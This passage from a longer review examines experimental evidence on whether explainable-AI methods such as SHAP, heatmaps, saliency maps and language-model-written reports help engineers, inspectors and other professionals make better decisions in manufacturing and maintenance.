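Experiments are easier in injection moulding, where a machine forces molten plastic into a mould, because each part takes seconds to make. In *Explainable AI for Correct Root Cause Analysis of Product Quality*, Muaz, Sajid and colleagues (2025) varied six machine settings in 77 planned combinations and made 20 parts with each. They trained a random forest and a neural network to predict a part's weight, then checked whether explanations identified the setting the researchers had moved from its middle value.

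SHAP ranked the altered setting first in every case except cooling time with the random forest. Another method, individual conditional expectation (ICE), varies one setting at a time for a single part and records how much the prediction changes. It always ranked packing time first, whichever setting had been altered.

SHAP should work well on this kind of data, because the researchers chose the settings themselves, so the settings were uncorrelated and had no hidden common causes. The test was also rather easy. A setting left at its middle value is close to the average, so it gets a small SHAP value almost automatically, and parts made with the same settings were in both the training and test data. ICE showed which setting could change the weight most, so it was not exactly wrong. Muaz and colleagues accept that adjusting packing time would correct the weight, but warn that it might spoil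 some other property of the part.

They didn't make new parts based on either method's results, and neither did Hong, Hong and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Enhancing the Product Quality of the Injection Process Using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the defect rate for car windshield mouldings fell from 1.00% to 0.21% with XGBoost and 0.13% with LightGBM. They used SHAP to choose the main settings and ICE to find a good range for each. They then counted the defects among parts in the factory's existing test data whose settings happened to be within those ranges.

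With XGBoost, this left 971 of 3,995 parts, with 2 defects. At the average rate, 971 parts would have had about 10, so the ranges do pick out better parts. But those parts might be better because they came from a good week or a good batch of plastic, and keeping the machine within the same ranges at another time might change nothing. The result also depends on how wide the ranges are. With the two wider versions, the XGBoost defect rate was 0.88%, barely an improvement. With the two narrower LightGBM versions, no parts were within the ranges. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that no defective parts are produced there, but with no parts to check, there is no evidence either way.

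Some researchers follow SHAP with causal discovery instead of an experiment. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) uses SHAP to select the important variables, then uses five causal discovery algorithms to diagram how those variables affect each other. The diagrams can help an engineer decide what to test, but they aren't an independent check on SHAP, because if the analyst drops a common cause for its low SHAP value, none of the five algorithms can restore it.

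There is less evidence on how engineers judge the explanations. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) describes software that recommends changes to a machine's settings and uses SHAP values to write an explanation of each recommendation. Two process engineers and a specialist in the machine found the explanations helpful and accurate, but their feedback was informal, and a formal user study is still to come.

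## A hydraulic system: showing input weights to chemical engineering students

*An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe G., 2021) tested whether people judge the state of a hydraulic system better when a decision aid explains its estimates. Twenty-four chemical engineering students at the University of Toronto judged whether valves, pumps and coolers were working normally, malfunctioning slightly or failing. They did somewhat better when they could see how much weight the aid gave each input, but the difference was not statistically significant.

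### Four displays and eight wrong estimates

The aid began as a random forest with thousands of trees and 68 inputs calculated from 17 sensors. That was too much for students to check in an experiment, so Rajabiyazdi and colleagues kept five inputs for each component. They chose average sensor readings that strongly influenced the forest and made sense in process engineering.

They also calculated the weights themselves instead of taking them from the forest. Each weight depended on how far a reading was past its threshold, and the five weights added up to one. The aid's estimate for each state was a weighted average of the probabilities that the five readings implied.

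These weights are not SHAP values, since they are shares of a total and never negative. The aid was designed to use them in its calculation, so they should have reflected that calculation more faithfully than many post-hoc explanations reflect a black-box model.

Each student used four displays, for 12 trials each:

- **No explanation:** the aid's estimate, a diagram of the system, graphs of the sensor readings, and a table of the probabilities for each state.
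- **Input weights:** the same display with a chart of the five weights.
- **Decision rules:** the same display with "if, then" rules for the inputs that had a weight of at least 0.2.
- **Both:** the same display with the weights and the rules.

The order of the displays varied between students, so that practice would not favour any one display. The students took four and a half hours on average, over two days.

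The aid was wrong in 8 of the 48 trials, two for each display. In four of these, it used an input that was not among the five prescribed by the imaginary company. In the other four, it gave the wrong weight to a reading, such as cooling efficiency, that the system calculates from several sensors. The company's rule was to give such a reading the least weight when it was within 0.5% of its threshold, because noise could push it to either side. Both kinds of mistake would be visible on a chart of the weights, so these trials were a good test of whether the chart helped.

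### The results

The table compares each explanation with the display without one. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and a higher ratio means students were right more often with the explanation. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanation had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Input weights | Decision rules | Both |
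|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the state correctly | 1.52 (*p* = 0.06) | 0.96 (*p* = 0.88) | 1.23 (*p* = 0.33) |
| Followed the aid when it was right | 1.61 (*p* = 0.07) | 0.88 (*p* = 0.60) | 1.19 (*p* = 0.48) |
| Rejected the aid when it was wrong | 1.43 (*p* = 0.42) | 1.30 (*p* = 0.55) | 1.43 (*p* = 0.42) |

(Rajabiyazdi and colleagues printed 0.17 instead of 1.19, but 0.17 is the logarithm of the odds ratio.)

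Workload, response time and trust in the aid did not change significantly either. The paper reports a *p*-value of 0.66 for the students' confidence in their own answers, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.06. One of the two is probably a misprint, so the displays may have affected confidence more than the paper suggests.

Rajabiyazdi and colleagues accurately report that they found no evidence for the common belief that showing a rationale improves reliance and performance, but this does not show that the weights had no effect. If students judged 80% of the trials correctly without an explanation, the estimated odds ratio of 1.52 would raise this to 86%. The published standard error gives a 95% interval of about 0.99 to 2.34, or anything from no improvement to 90% correct. A study of this size would reliably detect only an odds ratio of about 1.85 or more. Reliably detecting 1.52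 would have taken about 50 students.

The two results close to significance don't reinforce each other much. The aid was right in 10 of the 12 trials with each display, so "judged correctly" and "followed the aid when it was right" are mostly based on the same answers. Tests comparing all four displays at once gave *p*-values of 0.15 and 0.12 for these outcomes.

The experiment barely tested whether students would reject wrong estimates. Each of the 24 students saw two wrong estimates per display, which gave 48 chances to reject the aid with each display. If they rejected half of the wrong estimates without an explanation, the interval for the rejection rate with the weights runs from 38% to 77%, so the weights could have made rejection much less or much more likely. Reliably detecting a rise from 50% to 65% would take roughly 170 wrong estimates per display, assuming independent trials.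 Rejecting wrong estimates is half of appropriate reliance, and it is important in maintenance because the aid may be wrong far more often than one time in six. Most of the truck classifier's urgent alarms, for example, were false.

An explanation could also add little to this task, because Rajabiyazdi and colleagues had trained the students to read the five values, compare them with the thresholds, and average the resulting probabilities. Students who did this had their own answer to compare with the aid's. An engineer with 68 inputs and no such procedure might gain more from an explanation, or might misread it more often. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues accept that students might have benefited more if the model had not been simplified.

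The participants were not plant engineers, although ten had worked in the process industry, for about two years on average. An experienced engineer may know which sensor to distrust, and could use the weights to check whether the aid relied on it.

Rajabiyazdi and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which this kind of information improved people's performance and two in which it made performance worse. In one of the latter, people who received more information performed worse but said they understood the system better. A questionnaire about understanding would therefore have made the explanation look helpful.

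### Data scientists and SHAP plots

The students' charts were simple, with five positive weights that added up to one. SHAP plots are harder to read, even for people who build models. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave data scientists a model with deliberate faults in its data and tested whether explanations helped them find the faults.

The model used American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Kaur and colleagues planted six kinds of problem that data scientists had described in interviews. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, as if someone had filled in missing values badly. The model's predictions then jumped at that age.

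Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data. Five had SHAP plots of a gradient-boosted model, and six had a readable model like the EBM for shear walls. On average, they noticed about 2.5 of the six problems. Four noticed the problem with age 38, and only three noticed that education was in the data twice, in two forms. Yet they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One participant ran a separate test on age and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!"

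Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, using the same data and models. About half saw plots with labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important.

- **Understanding:** only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score axis meant on a plot for one prediction, and 1.9% on a plot for the whole model. These figures combine users of both tools.
- **Comparison of tools:** people with the readable model answered questions about the plots more accurately than people with SHAP, and found the task less demanding.
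- **Nonsensical plots:** the rearranged labels made people less confident that the model was reasonable. They did not significantly change how ready people thought it was for deployment, or how many people voiced suspicions.
- **Deployment:** 18.3% considered the model unready and 14.2% were neutral, so about two thirds leaned towards deploying it, although its data had the planted faults in every version.

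People with more machine-learning experience gave lower deployment ratings, as did those who read the plots more accurately. People who were more confident that the explanations were reasonable gave higher ratings.

These figures are from 2020, and data scientists may read SHAP plots better now. The survey participants could not explore the data themselves, and their answers had no consequences. But data scientists have more training for this than maintenance technicians, so the results are a reason to doubt that giving a technician the same plot will help.

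### Stated trust in a mine

In *Development and usability evaluation of VulcanH, a CMMS prototype*, Robatto Simard, Gamache and Doyon-Poulin (2024) had maintenance professionals test their software for planning the maintenance of underground mining vehicles. Nine experts from five Canadian mines used it to choose three loaders for servicing, prioritise the repairs and put the work on a calendar, once with ordinary scheduled maintenance and once with predictions of how many engine-hours each vehicle had left.

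The experts scored an average of 4.83 out of 7 on a questionnaire about their willingness to rely on the predictions. Seven of the nine followed the software's suggestions without questioning them. Robatto Simard and colleagues conclude that users will rely on predictions as long as they receive suitable explanations.

The study cannot establish this, because everyone had the same explanation while they worked, a confidence score beside each prediction. The experts compared other explanations only afterwards, by ranking four versions:

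1. The remaining engine-hours alone.
2. The engine-hours with a confidence score.
3. The same information with a written suggestion.
4. All of this with a graph of the likely remaining life.

Six of the nine ranked the most detailed version first. Some preferred the graph even though they did not fully understand it at first glance, while two found it too confusing to be useful. None of the versions included the reason for a prediction, such as high oil temperature, so the ranking is not evidence about SHAP either.

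Robatto Simard and colleagues had also written the predictions in advance and made them reliable. Following reliable advice is a good strategy with or without careful thought, so the experiment could not distinguish people who questioned the predictions from those who didn't. A few wrong predictions would have made the difference visible. The researchers also did not measure the quality of the schedules. They acknowledge this limitation and note that a poor schedule can cost a mine millions of dollars.

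The experts tended to agree strongly with a statement that they wished they had a good way to monitor the system's decisions, which suggests they did not want to trust it blindly.

### Few tests of maintenance decisions

Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* that the value of a maintenance system depends much less on the accuracy of its alerts than on what operators do in response. They also write that neither researchers nor practitioners agree on which explanations are relevant to maintenance.

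Later reviews suggest that this problem remains. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) concludes that data scientists can interpret SHAP and LIME attributions but factory operators can rarely act on them. In its example of a system that monitors workers' fatigue, SHAP identified chest sensor rotation and maximum heart rate as the main predictors, but the dashboard gave no instructions that a worker or scheduler could follow.

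*Human-in-the-Loop XAI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) covers 63 journal papers on maintenance systems that combine explanations with human judgement. It finds too few empirical studies of whether generative AI makes such systems easier to use, interpret and trust. Even those studies might not measure decisions. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), for instance, had ten novices and ten experts generate explanations with KernelSHAP and two other methods, and assessed usability and satisfaction.

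Other fields have better experimental designs and enough experiments for a meta-analysis. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) concerns predictions about business processes. Its participants made each decision before and after seeing an explanation, so the researchers could measure what the explanation changed. The style of the explanation and how accurate participants believed the model was both made a significant difference.

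*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment that compares several versions of Shapley values against a control with no explanation, using the same screen layout for each. The researchers record accuracy, confidence and time so that they can detect explanations that raise confidence without improving decisions. A maintenance team could use the same design with past alarms whose outcomes it knows.

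### Language models that write the advice

Some researchers now have a language model turn SHAP attributions into written advice instead of teaching operators to read SHAP charts. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, the software that recommends machine settings gives GPT-5 the SHAP values and some background on the physics of a grinding machine. GPT-5 writes the explanation, a separate program chooses the settings, and operators check each recommendation before using it.

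Tests have mostly evaluated the text of the explanations. According to *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks* (2026), one early study relied mainly on automatic measures of text similarity. In another, on optical networks, ChatGPT 3.5 wrote correct explanations 65% of the time. The models are much better now, but the tests are often still indirect. *Human Grounded Evaluation of Large Language Models for Optical Network Automation* (2026) used a language model to score 100 explanations from each competing model for correctness, scope and usefulness. These scores can identify badly written explanations, but they can't replace observing what operators do with good ones.

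*Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (Bayer, Lohr and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that answers questions about a model that predicts whether a robot arm will place a screw successfully. Twenty people with professional experience in AI rated eight answers from the viewpoint of a developer and eight from that of a factory worker. The ratings were generally middling to high, and varied more for the worker's role. The paper presents the system as supporting better decisions in manufacturing, but the participants made no decisions and only imagined the factory worker's viewpoint.

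In the most careful test of this kind, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise three stages of cutting-tool wear from vibration (*LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining*). They calculated attributions by replacing one input at a time with its average and recording how much the model's score changed. This method is simpler than SHAP and always gives the same result for the same prediction, but it ignores interactions between inputs.

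A language model then writes a report from the prediction, the five largest attributions, recent trends and a recommended action. Fixed rules choose the action (continue, replace the tool or have someone check it), and the language model is not allowed to change it.

These restrictions mattered. When the language model received only the prediction and its confidence, 228 of the 349 readable reports contained invented claims about inputs or trends. With the full evidence and detailed instructions, 550 of 552 reports were entirely faithful to the evidence, and the checking software could not read the other two. Two other language models did almost as well.

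Three engineers, each with over ten years' experience, then rated reports on 100 predictions without knowing who or what had written them. Among other things, they rated how confident they would be in deciding whether to replace the tool, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Version of the report | Average decision confidence |
|---|---|
| Basic template with fixed sentences | 2.98 |
| Improved template that groups inputs by effect and summarises trends | 3.58 |
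| Language model | 3.92 |

The improved template, which uses no language model, achieved almost two thirds of the gain. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute most of the benefit to how the reports organise the evidence, which a factory could reproduce with a few rules.

The engineers did not know the true state of the tools when they gave these ratings. Chen and colleagues mention only three wrong predictions in the evaluation, too few to test whether a fluent report makes people accept a mistake. Mistakes would be common on a new tool. The classifier scored 98.4% on a measure that balances missed and false detections when its training data included other cuts by the same tools, but only 55.9% when Chen and colleagues trained it on two tools and tested it on the third. The reports could be perfectly faithful to the classifier even when many of its predictions were wrong.

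Some of the attributions are also poor evidence about wear. The most influential input in one example report was the average of a vibration signal. Chen and colleagues explain that this average mainly reflects a sensor's offset and slow drift, so it may be a proxy for how long the tool has been cutting, as the time step may have been for the trucks. They forbid the language model to suggest physical causes, which prevents it from inventing a mechanism. But a machinist who reads that vibration supports a prediction of severe wear may still infer a physical cause.

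The system's warnings may do more than its explanations to help engineers judge when to rely on the classifier. The software flags a prediction for a human check when the classifier's confidence is below 85% or when it disagrees with a second classifier, if there is one. On a separate milling dataset, 25 of 146 predictions were wrong. The software flagged 24 of these and 21 correct ones, so only one of the 101 unflagged predictions was wrong. An engineer who inspected every flagged tool would catch nearly all the mistakes without reading the attributions.

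## Inspecting electronic products: heatmaps and the wider evidence on decisions

The best evidence that an explanation can improve decisions in a factory comes from a study of circuit board inspection, which used heatmaps instead of SHAP charts. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, to find defective boards with the help of an AI system. Some workers saw only the system's score for each board. Others also saw a heatmap colouring the parts of the image that look suspicious, and they did clearly better.

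### The Siemens experiment

The 48 workers had an average of 13.8 years' experience. Each judged the same 200 images of printed circuit boards, for a total of 9,600 assessments. Twenty-eight of the boards had a defect, such as a missing or wrong component. The workers had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per image. According to the preprint by Senoner and colleagues, everyone also had a picture of a faultless board for comparison.

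The AI system gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the system could be wrong, but not how often. They then randomly assigned workers to see the score alone or with a heatmap.

Because only 14% of the boards were defective, the main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faultless boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. A worker who approved everything would score 50%.

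| | Score alone | Score and heatmap | AI system by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |

The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 12.0. On average, a worker with heatmaps caught 26 of the 28 defects instead of 23, and wrongly rejected about one faultless board instead of eight. Both groups took about five seconds per board.

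Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI system alone. With heatmaps, the average worker beat the system, but by only 0.7 points. A factory that cared only about accuracy on these 200 images could have let the system decide. Workers would matter more if dust or a change in lighting made the system less reliable, but the experiment didn't include such conditions.

### Five wrong predictions

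The system's published accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and raising three false alarms. The percentages fit a split of 26 workers with heatmaps and 22 without. If so, the workers with heatmaps overruled 126 of 130 wrong predictions, and the others overruled 95 of 110. This difference is statistically significant, but it rests on those same five boards, and others might have given a different result.

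Almost all of the improvement came from boards that the system had judged correctly. On average, workers with only the score overruled about 13 of the 195 correct predictions, while workers with heatmaps overruled about 3. The average number of wrong predictions each worker accepted fell from roughly 0.7 to 0.15. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that heatmaps help people accept correct predictions than that they help people reject wrong ones.

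Senoner and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 113 radiologists in the United States, who each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, a gain of 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3). With heatmaps, the radiologists followed 82.1% of the correct predictions, compared with 72.4% without them, but overruled fewer of the wrong ones, 50.8% compared with 57.7%. Senoner and colleagues say heatmaps help because experts follow accurate predictions more often and overrule wrong ones more often, but only the factory results support both parts of this explanation.

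### Why a heatmap is easier to check

A heatmap is an attribution because it shows which parts of an image influenced the score. The Siemens heatmaps marked places where a board differed from a faultless one. Heatmaps are usually not Shapley values, though. One method covers part of the image with a grey square and records how much the prediction changes. Another uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to small changes inside the network. Neither averages over every order in which parts of the image could be added, so the colours need not add up to the difference between the score and a baseline.

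More importantly for the worker, a heatmap points to a spot on the board, where they can see whether the component is missing. This check takes a few seconds and is usually conclusive. It works even if the heatmap poorly describes how the system reached its score, as long as the heatmap points to the defect.

A SHAP value of 0.275 for a bearing's vibration also gives a technician something to check, but checking can only confirm that the vibration is high or expose a bad reading, as with the loose accelerometer. To find out whether the bearing is about to fail, the technician has to open the housing or wait.

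Senoner and colleagues do not claim that their result applies to sensor data. They note that tables of numbers need other explanation methods, and they leave tests of SHAP and LIME to future work. A project funded by the German research foundation DFG covers both explanations that highlight areas of a product image and explanations that name the process parameters an algorithm used to diagnose a fault, in a simulated chocolate factory.

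### When the highlight is in the wrong place

Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, varied how often the AI marked the right spot, which the Siemens experiment did not do. They ran two experiments, each with 30 people from a university's pool of volunteers. Participants saw pictures of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars and had five seconds to decide whether any bar was faulty. Before each picture, they read whether the AI had classified the mould as faulty. In half of each experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault.

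The researchers simulated the AI by writing the classifications and placing the boxes themselves, so they controlled every error. In 10% of the trials, the AI correctly reported a fault but the box marked an intact bar. The table shows the share of wrong decisions in the second experiment, which used only fractures, the hardest type of fault to see.

| What the AI did | Share of trials | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes |
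|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a fault, box in the right place | 46.7% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Reported a fault, box in the wrong place | 10% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed a fault, so no box | 10% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Reported a fault in an intact mould | 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Correctly reported no fault | 23.3% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the differences in the top two rows are statistically significant. Over all trials, boxes cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5% and the average response time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds.

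When the box was in the wrong place, the mould really was faulty, so the AI's classification was correct. Many participants looked at the box, saw an intact bar and wrongly decided that the mould was fine. Eye tracking supports this account. Participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds without boxes, and they looked at the real fault in 54% of these trials instead of 75%.

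The same habit helped them when the AI reported a fault in an intact mould. They checked the marked bar, found nothing and rejected the alarm a second sooner, without making more errors. The pattern was similar but weaker in the first experiment, which included easier faults. Correct boxes reduced errors from 19.3% to 5.0%, and misplaced boxes raised them from 17.2% to 27.4%.

If people kept reacting as they did in the second experiment, boxes would do more harm than good on the faulty moulds that the AI reported only if they were misplaced on more than about 55% of those moulds. But a factory should still find out which faults its highlights miss. If a system tends to mark the wrong place for one type of fault, more faults of that type will reach customers, even while the overall error rate falls.

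### Sixty-eight studies of saliency maps

Heatmaps that explain image classifiers are often called saliency maps. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of them, 47 of which compared saliency maps with no explanation. Of these 47, 55% reported some benefit, 30% some harm and 70% no effect on at least one measure. The shares add up to more than 100% because one study can report several outcomes, and they don't show how large the effects were.

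Whether saliency maps helped people depended most on the task. They helped fairly consistently when people were judging the AI, for example by looking for signs that it relied on the wrong part of an image. When people had to classify the image themselves, the maps rarely helped, and only when the AI was right. Medical experts usually gained nothing, and neither did experts looking for mines in sonar images.

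This does not necessarily contradict the Siemens result, because the review hardly covers tasks like the one at Siemens, where the difficulty is finding a small defect. Müller excluded studies of target detection because they compared people who had both an AI and an explanation with people who had neither. Müller also excluded simulated systems, which rules out the chocolate experiments. Müller expects highlights to be most useful when the main question is where something is, because highlights show location.

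The review also casts doubt on whether people use saliency maps as evidence. Deliberately distorting the maps had surprisingly little effect on people's performance. In one reviewed study, people estimated ages from photographs of faces equally well with normal and distorted maps. In another, sensible-looking maps made people agree with the AI whether or not it was right.

### The 2026 meta-analysis

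A meta-analysis by Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combines 33 experiments on classification tasks from 27 articles, covering all kinds of data, not just images. Haag expressed each result as a standardised difference, the gap between two groups' average accuracy divided by the typical spread between individuals. If people's scores typically vary by 10 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points.

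| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI and no aid (4,589 participants) | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI and unexplained AI (7,706 participants) | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns about bias | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
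| Counterfactuals (changes that would alter the prediction) | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

All rows after the first compare AI with explanations to AI without them. Most of the improvement over working without help therefore comes from the AI's predictions, and the explanations add little. The Siemens effect is about 1.0 on this scale and the radiologists' about 0.5, both far above the average of 0.09.

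Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger effects of explanations, and the three risk groups differed by a statistically significant amount. Common problems were unclear random assignment and excluding participants after assignment. Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero. Haag concludes that the true benefit is probably even smaller than 0.09.

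The Siemens experiment does fairly well by these standards. The researchers assigned workers at random and registered their hypotheses in advance. They excluded 8 of 56 workers (14%), and Haag treats exclusions above 10% as a concern. But the researchers had also registered the exclusion rules in advance, and their conclusions held when they included those workers.

Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation (*p* = 0.49) and concludes that type alone does not systematically affect performance, but the intervals are too wide to rule out moderate differences. The analysis also groups SHAP values and heatmaps together as attributions, so it can't show whether one helps more than the other. Haag suggests that an explanation's fit with the task matters more than its type, which agrees with the Siemens result.

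An average effect near zero can also hide large effects in opposite directions. In the second chocolate experiment, the boxes nearly eliminated errors in one situation and almost doubled them in another. With the five situations weighted equally, however, the average error rate is 23.5% without boxes and 23.2% with them.

### When people reject wrong advice

To measure reliance properly, researchers need to know what a person would have decided alone. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) describes a design in which people decide, see the AI's advice, and then decide again. Researchers can then measure how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who were right keep their answer against wrong advice. The Siemens workers made only one decision per board, so the 96.9% of wrong predictions they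 overruled includes defects they would have spotted anyway.

Casolin and colleagues tested attributions, examples and a combination of the two on 274 people. None improved reliance compared with advice alone, and explanations with examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about choosing job applicants, based on five experiments with 1,403 students and personnel staff. The hydraulic study also found no significant benefit.

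*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model made people rely on the AI more but hardly changed the accuracy of their decisions. Much of the increase in reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong. This is a reason for caution about systems that turn SHAP values into written advice for operators.

These results may arise because people weigh the effort of checking against the consequences of a mistake, an account Casolin and colleagues take from Vasconcelos and others. In five studies, explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice when they were easy to understand, and people used them more when accuracy earned a bigger reward. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment on language models with consistent results. Explanations alone increased reliance on both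 right and wrong answers, while links to sources and visible inconsistencies in wrong explanations were associated with less reliance on wrong answers.

Whether users can reject wrong advice therefore probably depends most on whether they can check it, and many engineering predictions can't be checked by eye. A machinist can look at a cutting tool that a classifier calls worn, but nobody can look at a column and see that it will fail in shear in the next earthquake. An engineer can test that prediction independently, without a SHAP chart, by checking the number of stirrups against the drawings and calculating the shear strength.

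Engineers usually meet the condition of being expert users, but the evidence that expertise matters is mixed. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with untrained people recruited online, heatmaps still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as for the factory workers. The radiologists were experts, yet they overruled fewer wrong predictions with heatmaps than without. Expertise can help only if the explanation refers to something the expert knows about, so a mechanic can do little with an input called 397_31.

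The time available for each inspection varies more. An engineer assessing a building may have days to examine one structural member. A workshop acting on the truck classifier's alarms would have to inspect about 57 healthy vehicles for every one about to fail, and each inspection takes far longer than a glance at a circuit board.

Finally, people need to see enough errors to learn when the model goes wrong. Müller and colleagues note that, in earlier research on visual cues, people depended more on cues that were more reliable, and made more errors when one of those cues was wrong. Engineers often don't find out whether a prediction was right. If a technician replaces a bearing after an alarm, nobody learns whether the old one would have failed unless someone inspects it. An engineer may never see an earthquake test a prediction about a column. False alarms are easier to learn from, provided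 the workshop records what it finds.

A company can make up for some of this by training people on old cases with known outcomes, including cases the model got wrong. In Müller's review, one of the few consistent benefits of saliency maps for people classifying images came from using them in training. People who saw the maps as feedback while learning to tell similar categories apart did better on a later test.
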